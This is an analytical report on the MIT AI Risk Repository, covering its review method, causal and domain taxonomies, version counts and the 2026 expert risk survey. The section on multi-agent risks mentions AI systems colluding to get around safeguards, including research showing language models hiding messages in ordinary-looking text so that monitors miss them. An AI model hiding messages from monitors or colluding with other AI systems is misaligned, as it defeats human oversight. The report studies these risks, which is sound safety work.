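# The MIT AI Risk Repository since 2024: new versions, taxonomy changes and the living review

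## What the AI Risk Repository is and how its first version was made

The AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It was built by researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the technical and economic foundations of computing, with colleagues at the University of Queensland and elsewhere. They gathered documents in which other people had already classified AI risks, copied out the categories, and sorted them in two ways, by cause and by kind of hazard or harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version on 14 August 2024, with 777 entries from 43 documents. By December 2025 the database had 1,725 entries. Anyone can copy all of it as a spreadsheet from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

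### One word, several risks

People who write about AI risk don't share a vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, the journal article on the project, give the example of "privacy". Some authors use the word for the danger that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data, while others mean freedom from government surveillance. A company could deal thoroughly with only one of these and still report that it had covered privacy. Authors also give the same risk different names. Psychologists call both kinds of confusion "jingle jangle fallacies".

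In the launch statement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, Slattery worried that decision-makers would pick up one incomplete overview and not know what it left out. The team's figures give this concern some support. The average classification mentioned 34% of the team's final 23 kinds of risk, and the broadest, a 2024 work on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned about 70%. But the team assembled its list of risks from all the classifications together, so almost any single document was bound to fall short of it, and a paper about language models need not cover everything else.

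At launch, Neil Thompson, who heads MIT FutureTech, described the database as a "comprehensive checklist". The plan was to compare the list with what organisations do about AI risk and look for gaps.

### The people

The work has ten authors. Peter Slattery is first author, and MIT CSAIL named Slattery as project lead in August 2024. By November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page listed Slattery as Engagement Lead, Alexander Saeri as Project Director and Thompson as supervising principal investigator. The initiative, also at MIT FutureTech, is a larger programme that now includes the repository.

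According to the contribution statement in the journal article, Slattery, Saeri, Emily Grundy and Jess Graham collected and analysed the data, and Slattery, Saeri and Michael Noetel wrote the first draft. The supervisors were Noetel, Thompson, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, Stephen Casper of MIT CSAIL, James Dao and Soroush Pour. Dao and Pour work for Harmony Intelligence, which sells evaluations of AI risks, and Slattery and colleagues declare this as a potential conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work but had no part in the design or analysis.

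### The search of April 2024

The team looked for documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks and applied it across sectors and places. On 4 April 2024, they searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers. A document matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a term such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". These searches, together with citations and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 unique records.

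Two authors screened titles and abstracts, without reading all of them, using ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' decisions and moves likely matches to the front of the queue. They first judged the same 23 records separately and agreed on 21. Each then labelled a random 1% of the search results, 264 records between them, to train the model. They then worked down the queue, planning to stop once they had met four conditions, including seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row and finding four key papers they already knew belonged in the review.

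They met three of the conditions, but one of the four key papers never appeared. The model had ranked it several thousand records further down, which they attributed to a bug. They switched to a neural network, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. This was a decent fix, and they then rechecked records they had rejected. But the error shows that a relevant paper could be far down the queue, and no human looked at the 9,343 records left at the software's stopping point.

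The screeners checked 7,945 records, and the team assessed 91 documents in full and included 43. The database search found only 21 of these, fewer than half. Another 13 came from following references and citations, and experts suggested the remaining nine. Part of the reason the search missed these documents must be that some of this literature is published outside academic channels. Google Scholar did not index three of the 43.

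The team excluded documents about a single industry, country, AI product or type of risk, and anything not in English. They added two of the exclusion rules after registering their protocol, one for documents about only one category of risk and one for documents about the sources of risk or how to assess it. Because of these exclusions, someone interested in medical diagnostics, for example, will probably do better with a specialist classification, as Slattery and colleagues advise.

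The 43 remaining documents were 17 journal articles, 16 preprints, six conference papers and four reports. All but four dated from after 2020. Twelve of the corresponding authors were from the United States, eight from China and six from the United Kingdom. Only three of the documents explicitly defined "risk". The team borrowed a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, under which an AI risk is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI.

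### From documents to rows

A *source framework* is a published document that proposes its own classification of AI risks and from which the repository takes entries. A *risk entry* is one row of the database. It records a category or subcategory of risk from a source framework in the original wording, with the title, description and page number. Five team members extracted the entries using a shared spreadsheet template that they had tested and revised on sample papers.

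Each category and subcategory gets its own row, and a danger gets a new row each time another framework includes it. The 777 rows in Version 1 therefore cover fewer than 777 distinct dangers. Two of the 43 documents contained no usable risk categories, so all the rows come from the other 41.

*Coding* means assigning an entry to categories in the repository's own taxonomies. Three authors coded the entries, one person per entry, and discussed them when needed. They followed a strict rule of coding what the source's authors wrote, without guessing at what they meant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code every entry would have reduced the chance of bias or error, and that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would reach the same codes.

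### Two taxonomies

The team first hoped for a single classification but gave that up because the source frameworks were of two kinds. Some described how, when or why AI might become dangerous, with little about specific harms, while others listed harms without exploring their causes. The categories of one kind were useless for sorting the contents of the other. The team therefore created the Causal Taxonomy and the Domain Taxonomy, and classifies each entry in both if its wording allows.

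Under the Causal Taxonomy a coder makes three choices about each entry.

| Choice | Main levels | "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: a person's decision or action causes the risk. AI: the system's decision or action causes it. | Some other cause, or an ambiguous one |
| Intent | Intentional: the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Unintentional: it is an unexpected result. | The source does not specify, or covers both |
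| Timing | Pre-deployment: the risk arises before end users have the product. Post-deployment: it arises afterwards. | The source names no stage, or covers both |

An entry about the energy use of AI models is coded "Other" for timing because training and operation both consume power. Vague entries are also coded "Other", so readers can't tell from the code alone which reason applies.

The team could code 668 of the 777 entries this way. Most of the rest lacked enough detail, and 43 did not describe a risk. The team coded AI systems as the cause in 51% of entries and humans in 34%. The risk occurred after deployment in 65% of entries and before deployment in 10%. These percentages reflect how authors phrase their categories rather than where AI risk comes from.

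The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by hazard or harm. It had seven domains and 23 subdomains in Version 1, and the team added a 24th subdomain in April 2025.

| Domain | Subdomains in Version 1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy by leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
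| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
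| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; AI possessing dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights |

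These domains overlap. Disinformation that someone produces with AI could fit under misinformation or malicious actors. The coder has to choose the single most relevant category, so counts by domain hide some of the overlap.

### How the team built them

The method was *best-fit framework synthesis*, which comes from health research. Reviewers pick an existing classification that looks roughly right and code a sample of the collected material against it. They look for common themes in whatever does not fit, then change the categories to make room for it. They code more material and repeat the process until the categories stop changing. This is much faster than building categories from nothing, but the starting classification influences how reviewers see the material, and its way of dividing up the subject can survive every revision.

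To classify the causes of risks, the team started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI* (2016), which combines two stages (before and after deployment) with four origins of danger (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or from the AI system itself) to get eight pathways. The team first divided this into cause, intent and timing. In the first round, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad to apply because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor". After a second round with two coders, the team reduced each category to two main options and an "other". In the third round, four experts and likely users reviewed the taxonomy. One objected that an AI system may be only a tool, like a gun used to shoot someone, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". Another suggested recording how severe and how probable each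 risk is. The team left that for later work, so Version 1 gives no guidance on which risks matter most.

The team started its domain taxonomy with the *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published in 2022. It had six areas and 20 subcategories. Saeri coded 100 entries against it and discussed with Slattery the ones that didn't fit. The most common of these concerned the safety and technical failings of AI systems and attacks on them. The team added a seventh area for safety and technical failings, widened the second to include security, and created subcategories for competitive races and governance failures. In the second round, Saeri coded another 100 entries, and the team reworded labels that made sense only for systems that produce text.

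Saeri then coded the remaining 577 and shared the result with all the co-authors. Some entries in the subcategory "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" described systems acting against the intent of their developers or users, while others described abilities, such as persuading people or helping to obtain weapons. A system can have such abilities without having goals that conflict with human ones, and a malicious person can exploit them. The team therefore split the subcategory and created "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which raised the number of subcategories from 22 to 23.

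### One risk from source to code

Weidinger and colleagues' paper is also one of the 43 source frameworks, and its second area, "Information Hazards", includes the subcategory "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". The paper describes this subcategory in one sentence: a language model can "remember" private data from its training material and leak it. The extractor copies the name, the description and the parent category into a new row. An outside website, PromptRiskDB, reproduces that row with its codes as *Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information*. The parent category has its own row, which PromptRiskDB reproduces as *Risk area 2*.

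The causal codes for the leak are AI, unintentional and post-deployment. It is unintentional because nobody is trying to cause it, and post-deployment because it happens when the model is in use. The entity is AI because the rule is to code the sentence, and the sentence is about what the model does. That code is more debatable, since somebody chose to train the model on private data, and a coder looking for the responsible party could have argued for "human". If Weidinger and colleagues had written about an attacker who crafts prompts to extract the data, the natural codes would have been human and intentional.

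The entry goes under privacy and security in the Domain Taxonomy, in the subdomain for leaking or inferring sensitive information. An entry about governments using AI to watch their citizens would go under malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain that includes surveillance, even if its authors had also called it "privacy".

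## How the database grew from 777 to 1,725 entries

The team published four versions of the database between August 2024 and December 2025.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 1,725 |

As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its own resources listed no repository update after December 2025. In April 2026, the initiative published a separate product, which CSET's notice *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes as a map of over 1,000 AI governance documents. CSET is a Georgetown University research centre that worked on the map.

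### What each update added

Version 2 added 13 documents dating from 2018 to 2024, including several from governments, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). One is the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, which lists risks and proposes actions against them. Another is China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications. The longest list is probably AIR 2024, a preprint in which Zeng and colleagues derived more than 300 risk categories from US, EU and Chinese regulations and the policies of 16 AI developers. The additions also include a journal article by Coghlan and Parker on how AI could harm nonhuman animals.

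Version 3 added the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose interim edition was already in Version 2. It also added a paper by Gipiškis and colleagues that covers 19 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other framework at the time. A paper by Hammond and colleagues, also added in Version 3, covers multi-agent risks, the subject of the new 24th subdomain.

For Version 4, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The additions also include a classification that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and a report from MITRE, a US research organisation, that used 135 incidents with chatbots. Others cover particular kinds of system, such as robots and AI agents that do scientific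 research.

The mix of documents also changed. Version 1 had 17 journal articles and four reports from governments, companies and similar bodies, while Version 4 has 25 journal articles and 15 reports.

### Totals that don't quite match

Version 3 added nine frameworks to those in Version 2, according to the initiative's version history. In the April 2025 edition of their paper, Slattery and colleagues count 22 new documents because they count from the original search and so include the 13 added in Version 2.

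The MIT AI Risk Initiative announced about 200 new risk categories for Version 4, but the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. No source explains the gap. The team may have dropped some rows late, or someone may have rounded the figure up. The smaller number is more believable, because the same announcement puts the new total at "over 1,700", and 200 additions would have taken it past 1,800. The rounded figures in the version history (about 770, 300, 600 and 200) also add up to about 1,870, which is 145 too many.

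The initiative says the 13 new frameworks in Version 2 added about 300 categories in total, but one of them, AIR 2024, has more than 300 by itself. Either the team entered only part of AIR 2024 or the total is too low, and no source shows which.

The announcement of Version 4 still ends with a stock description of the repository as "over 1,600 risks extracted from 65 published frameworks", which was true of Version 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's main page now lists more than 1,700 risks and 74 frameworks.

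### What the total counts

As in Version 1, the database adds a new row each time another document describes the same risk, so it contains fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. Version 1 included three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover exactly the same 13 subdomains. The database also includes both the interim and final editions of the International AI Safety Report. By April 2025, 63% of the frameworks with usable categories, or about 40 documents, mentioned unfair discrimination, and each has at least one row for it.

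The total of 1,725 entries includes some that are not risks. In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues report that they could code 1,506 of the entries by domain (87%) and 1,480 by cause (86%). Of the 245 they could not code by cause, 136 had too little information and 87 did not fit the team's definition of a risk. One of the 87 reads "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation would be a danger.

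That leaves 22 entries unaccounted for. In April 2025 the corresponding figures added up to the full 1,612, so the discrepancy is new. The article mentions that some descriptions, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad to code. These may be the missing 22, but the article doesn't give their number.

The total includes duplicates, so it is easy to misread as a count of distinct risks. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* said that Version 3 had 1,612 "unique" entries. The team's own journal article adds to the confusion by wrongly referring to "1,725 distinct risks" in its introduction, although its results section accurately calls them "potential risks". None of these sources gives a total with the duplicates removed.

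The total also depends on how finely authors divide their lists. Version 1 averaged about 19 entries per framework with usable categories. If Version 2 had about 1,080 entries, the nine frameworks added in Version 3 averaged almost 60 each, and the nine added in Version 4 averaged about 13. The jump in early 2025 therefore came from a few very long lists and does not show that researchers had discovered hundreds of new risks.

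### Why the percentages moved

The team recalculated its main findings as the database grew.

| Finding | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the cause | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Humans as the cause | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Average coverage per framework | 34% of 23 subdomains | 8 of 24 subdomains | 8 of 24 subdomains |

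Nearly all the change came between Version 1 and Version 3. The share of entries with AI as the cause fell by ten percentage points. The share with humans as the cause rose by about five points, as did the share labeled "Other", which went from about 15% to 20%.

The shares describe the entries in the database, but some readers took the original ones as facts about AI. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the 2024 figures and concluded that "it's the machine's fault". The share attributed to AI then fell ten points in eight months and levelled off, and it isn't plausible that AI's responsibility for risks changed in that way. The versions also don't form a time series, because the team adds a framework when it finds and accepts it, whatever its age. Version 2 added a literature review from 2018, and Version 4 added a British government paper from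 2023.

The choice of documents is a better explanation, and the published figures allow a rough check. The team had coded 668 entries by cause in Version 1 and 1,390 in Version 3. If it did not change the old codes, it added 722 coded entries, and the percentages imply that it attributed about 32% of these to AI and 44% to humans. So the new entries were quite different from the old ones.

Part of the reason may be that the new documents pay more attention to misuse. In Version 3, humans are the cause in 70% to 79% of entries in each of the three subdomains for malicious actors, while AI is the cause in 90% of entries about false or misleading information. The additions included Ferrara's review of malicious uses of generative AI and the categories Zeng and colleagues drew from regulations and company policies, which often restrict what people may do with a system.

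But the coding arrangements changed at the same time. Three authors shared the coding for Version 1. From Version 2 onwards, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a single author has both extracted and coded the entries for each update. A coder who was slightly more cautious with ambiguous sentences would put more of them under "Other", and that share did rise. The published figures aren't enough to separate this effect from that of the choice of documents. A later coder could test for it with little effort by recoding a sample of the Version 1 entries without seeing the original codes.

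The coders follow the wording of the source documents, so the split between risks attributed to AI and to humans partly reflects how sentences are phrased. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that writers who hold developers responsible for bias may still write "the model generates…". The journal article nevertheless suggests that regulators could use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (38% elsewhere in the article) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. This is odd, because a biased hiring model may need a change in what its developers do even if the source attributes the bias to the model.

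Timing moved by only three points, too little to interpret given everything else that changed. The article also says that judging the right balance between risks before and after deployment would require evidence about their frequency and severity, which it doesn't have.

The 22 added frameworks cover more subdomains on average than the original ones. Averaging the individual counts in the Version 3 paper gives 9.8 subdomains for the additions and 7.8 for the original frameworks with usable categories. Reported average coverage looks flat because the 34% for Version 1 is a mean, or about 7.8 subdomains per framework, while the eight subdomains reported for Version 3 match the median given elsewhere in the paper. The typical new framework still left out more than half the list, though one covers a single subdomain and another covers 19.

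### Likelihood and severity

These counts don't measure how much each risk matters. A risk can have a hundred rows because it is serious, or because it is familiar and easy to describe. Slattery and colleagues concede that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The omission is awkward because many of their sources define risk in terms of likelihood and severity. Eight of the 65 frameworks in Version 3 explicitly define "risk", and six of those definitions combine the probability of harm with its size.

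The initiative's answer is an expert survey, presented under the heading "Priority AI Risks". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about the 24 subdomains. Five of the repository's authors (Saeri, Graham, Noetel, Slattery and Thompson) formed the core team. The experts came from 37 countries, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, and included academics, policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk in large companies. Many of the experts also co-authored the paper.

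The team ran three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. In each round of a Delphi study, experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, and between rounds they read what the others wrote and can revise their ratings. They can clear up misunderstandings this way without deferring to whoever is most senior.

For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the years 2025 to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts considered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible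 harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the five-year period as a compromise between grounded judgement and the need to capture emerging risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5 each. The average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%). The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information.

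Even with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks had a probability above 5%, and five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

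These ratings show that the objection to the counts was sound. Competitive dynamics made up only 1% of entries in Version 3 but tied for first place in severity. The five risks that the experts rated most severe made up about 17% of entries, the same share as just two subdomains outside the top five, toxic content and lack of capability or robustness. Judged by the experts' ratings, priorities based on the number of entries would have been badly wrong.

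The experts may be wrong, and Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as averages of subjective belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that the severity levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. For example, a million deaths and $100 billion of damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause, are each enough for "catastrophic", though they are hardly comparable. The paper's summary of the scale also leaves a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin above $100 billion.

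The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. AI welfare also fits badly, since none of the ten areas covers harm to AI systems. To rate it, the experts had to adapt the human and civil rights column. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the team left this risk out of its main chart.

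The 10% line deserves particular caution. The paper uses it as a reference level for comparing risks, and the team notes that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, goes further and argues that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That argument holds only if the probabilities are roughly correct, which a Delphi study can't establish. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data or the analysis.

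The survey also does not rate individual entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, plots severity and likelihood for each of the 24 risks as a whole. "Exposure to toxic content", for instance, is rated as a single risk, although it includes both profanity and child sexual abuse material.

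## How the taxonomies changed and how well they fit new material

The number of entries more than doubled, but the categories hardly changed. The Domain Taxonomy has had the same seven domains since August 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) report on Version 2 still lists 23 subdomains. The team has since kept all the original subdomains and added only one, subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks", in April 2025.

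The new material also fell into the domains in much the same proportions as the old, and no domain's share of entries moved by more than two percentage points between Version 1 and Version 4. This could mean that the team chose good categories in 2024, or it could be because coders have to put each usable entry somewhere and a broad label such as "lack of capability or robustness" can fit many different entries. Slattery and colleagues don't report how many entries received a code but fitted it badly, and we would need that count to judge the taxonomy.

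In the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has them the other way round, so anyone combining data from the two should match subdomains by name. The definitions of 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals, also differ. In the paper, misaligned behaviour may lead an AI system to use dangerous capabilities such as deception, whereas on the website, using those capabilities may lead to misaligned behaviour.

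### Risks among several AI systems

Subdomain 7.6 covers risks that arise when AI systems act autonomously and interact with one another. Its description in the paper's supplement draws mainly on Hammond and colleagues (2025) and distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. In one example from Hammond and colleagues, some driving models had learned American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles, and others had learned Indian ones. Their shared goal was to clear a path, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

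In a conflict, agents have different but overlapping goals and compete in harmful ways. They might fight over a shared resource or escalate a military confrontation. Slattery and colleagues add that AI could make coercion and extortion easier.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Pricing systems in a market may learn to collude because doing so is most profitable. Agents may also cooperate to get around safeguards. The supplement cites a 2024 paper by Motwani and colleagues, who showed that advanced language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text without equally capable monitoring systems detecting them.

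In the driving example, no single model needs to be faulty. Each follows a convention that works when all the others follow it too, and the traffic jam comes from mixing models with different conventions. A developer who tests one model at a time could therefore miss the problem. The supplement lists other conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may lack information about each other or have no way to make a believable promise. Small changes can cascade through a network, feedback loops can make it unstable, and competition can reward agents that behave badly. A group of agents may also develop capabilities or goals that none of its members has.

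The one-sentence definition in the taxonomy mentions conflict and collusion but leaves out miscoordination, so a coder needs the longer description as well.

Multi-agent risks (7.6) make up 3% of entries in Version 4 and appear in 7% of documents, which is only five documents, three added in Version 3 and two in Version 4. None of the 56 frameworks in Version 2 has an entry there. Either nobody had raised the theme before, or the team did not recode older entries when it created the category. The 3% share is also largely due to documents that list many multi-agent risks each. Competitive dynamics, by comparison, appears in three times as many documents but accounts for only 1% of entries. Hammond and colleagues' paper probably supplied many of the multi-agent entries, since all its codable entries are in 7.6.

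AI welfare and rights is smaller still, with under 1% of entries and 3% of documents. This subdomain covers the possibility that AI systems come to feel pleasure and pain and that people then mistreat them. The two documents are a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues and a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues. Uuk and Slattery co-wrote both the second document and the repository. The percentages for the subdomain's causal codes are all exact thirds, so it may contain as few as three entries.

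In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues argue that future frameworks should pay more attention to both themes. They say that AI systems increasingly interact with each other, and that AI welfare deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't depend on the counts.

### The new meaning of "other"

The Causal Taxonomy still has the same three choices with the same main options. The definitions of "other" have changed, though.

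| Choice | "Other" in the 2024 paper | "Other" in the 2026 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Some other cause, or an ambiguous one | Human-AI interaction, or an ambiguous or unspecified cause |
| Intent | The source does not clearly specify intent | Same |
| Timing | The source does not clearly specify a time | Both before and after deployment, or no clearly specified time |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website lists the 74 frameworks of Version 4 but still uses the 2024 definitions. The new wording therefore probably came with the March 2026 journal article, not the 2025 database updates.

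The change to timing only documents what coders were already doing. The change to entity goes further, because "other" now explicitly includes risks that arise from human-AI interaction and not from either one alone. But the team seems to have redefined the category without recoding existing entries. The share of entries under "other" was about 20% in both Version 3 and Version 4, and it would probably have risen if the team had moved interaction cases there from "human" and "AI". The supplement published with the new edition also still describes "other" as covering cases where the cause is ambiguous or is neither a human nor an AI system, and doesn't mention interaction.

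The 2026 definition also drops "some other cause". Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which the team started from, included dangers from the environment, and one of the source frameworks mentions aliens. Read strictly, the new definition has no place for a flood that disables a data centre, because the cause is neither human nor AI and isn't ambiguous.

### Animals, disinformation and robots

In Version 2, Slattery and colleagues added Coghlan and Parker's article on harm to nonhuman animals but did not create a subdomain for the subject. They coded all its usable entries under environmental harm, in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which is a poor fit. The definition of environmental harm covers the energy use of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware, and the longer description doesn't mention animals either. If a self-driving car hits a dog, for example, the harm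 has nothing to do with energy use or hardware materials. Coghlan and Parker's entries also include intentional harms, so deliberate cruelty can end up in the same category as carbon emissions. Someone interested in animals has to search the text of the database, because they can't find these entries by category.

Disinformation fits two domains but is easier to classify, because the supplement fairly clearly assigns accidental false information to misinformation and deliberate deception to malicious actors. The codes mostly follow this rule. In the subdomain that includes disinformation, 89% of entries are coded as intentional and none as unintentional. Under false or misleading information, 9% are coded as intentional, which is a little odd given the definition. Because of the rule, a reader who filters the database for misinformation will miss most of the material on propaganda.

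Autonomous weapons raise the same problem. They can malfunction and cause unintended harm, but Slattery and colleagues treat them mainly as misuse because people usually decide to deploy them.

Version 4 added a paper by Perlo and colleagues on "embodied" AI, meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world, such as robots. The paper divides the risks of these systems into informational, economic, social and physical ones. The repository team spread its entries over nine subdomains and all seven domains. Every entry fits somewhere, but the taxonomy has no category for physical harm, so a user can't retrieve the risks of robots as a group. None of the entries are under lack of capability or robustness, where one might expect to find accidents such as a robot dropping something on a person.

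In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues predict that new categories of risk will emerge where the existing domains meet, giving robots with language models as an example. A database that allows only one domain code per entry is badly suited to recording such risks. Allowing a second code would be a simple fix, although it would make the percentages harder to interpret.

### What earns a theme its own category

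Best-fit framework synthesis lets Slattery and colleagues add a category when entries don't fit the existing ones. They set no minimum number of entries or documents for doing so, and none is apparent from their decisions.

AI welfare got its own subdomain in Version 1, although only one document mentioned it. In its notes, the team called it a "minor theme" and justified placing it under AI safety on the grounds that "safety" could include the safety of AI systems from humans. Harm to animals was also mentioned in only one document but did not get a subdomain. An early draft of the taxonomy had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which the team removed in the next draft without giving a reason in the notes. The notes cover only the making of Version 1, so they contain no explanation for the later addition of multi-agent risks.

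The pattern suggests that the team informally considers whether it can stretch an existing label to cover the theme and how important the theme is.

The draft's "Environmental harm" category could cover harm to animals, but no category could cover AI welfare. Importance is also a defensible reason to include AI welfare, since a checklist that aims to be complete should include dangers that few people mention. But by that standard the case for animals is at least as strong, because a dog's sentience is much less doubtful than a language model's.

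The choice affected the 2026 expert survey, which rated risks by subdomain and so produced a rating for AI welfare but none for harm to animals.

### What the authors concede

Slattery and colleagues call for a study with external coders, since nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would reach the same codes. The high agreement figures in their article cover only the selection of documents, not the coding. A proper study would have several outsiders code the same sample and would correct for chance agreement, because two people who assigned the entity codes at random, in the proportions found in Version 4, would still agree on about 36% of entries. Until someone does such a study, small differences between categories don't mean much.

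Another objection is that a choice between human and AI causes is too simple, because many risks come from how people and systems interact. The authors accept this too, but reply that "other" can hold such cases and that the source frameworks rarely discuss interaction explicitly. The reply is only partly convincing. Overreliance on AI is clearly a case of interaction, yet the codes again follow the wording of the sources, and the supplement shows 45% of the overreliance entries under "human", 23% under "AI" and only 32% under "other".

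The problem is worse for multi-agent risks. The team coded 66% of them as caused by AI, but the Causal Taxonomy can't distinguish one AI system from a group of them, and the category is meant to cover risks for which no single system need be at fault.

The split between "before" and "after" deployment has a similar weakness, because developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. If retraining on user conversations gives a chatbot a bias, the risk arises after one deployment and before the next. Slattery and colleagues concede that their categories simplify this cycle. This affects some subjects far more than others. Timing is "other" for 55% of entries on competitive dynamics and 48% of those on AI pursuing its own goals, but for only 6% of those on fraud. Members of the team have since used a separate classification by stage of the AI lifecycle in their work on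 governance documents, and it may be a better model for the repository too.

### Incidents, mitigations and laws

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also applied its categories to other kinds of material. Its AI Incident Tracker classifies real incidents from public reports by risk domain and cause. According to the Initiative's index, the tracker also records the type and severity of harm, who suffered it, the alleged developer and any effect on national security. Severity is an important addition because the repository doesn't record it. The cause of an incident is also a fact that someone can investigate, unlike the cause given in a risk entry.

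The initiative made a separate taxonomy of mitigations, or measures that reduce risk, and still calls it a draft. The taxonomy groups mitigations into governance, technical, operational, and transparency and accountability controls. A separate taxonomy makes sense because one measure, such as an outside audit, can address many risks. The initiative warns users not to treat a list of measures as evidence that they work. A prototype website, the AI Risk Navigator, links the risks, incidents, mitigations, governance documents and expert ratings.

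The governance map is the largest test of the Domain Taxonomy on outside material. It uses AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws, policies and similar documents. The October 2025 pilot covered over 950 documents, but CSET and the MIT researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, so even perfect agreement would show little about the rest.

For the April 2026 update, a language model rated over 1,000 documents on how well they cover each of the 24 subdomains. CSET and the MIT team replaced the pilot's five-point scale with a three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

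| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The two smallest subjects in this map, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, are also rare in the repository. The gap in coverage of power centralization is more troubling, because the experts surveyed in 2026 put that risk among the five most severe.

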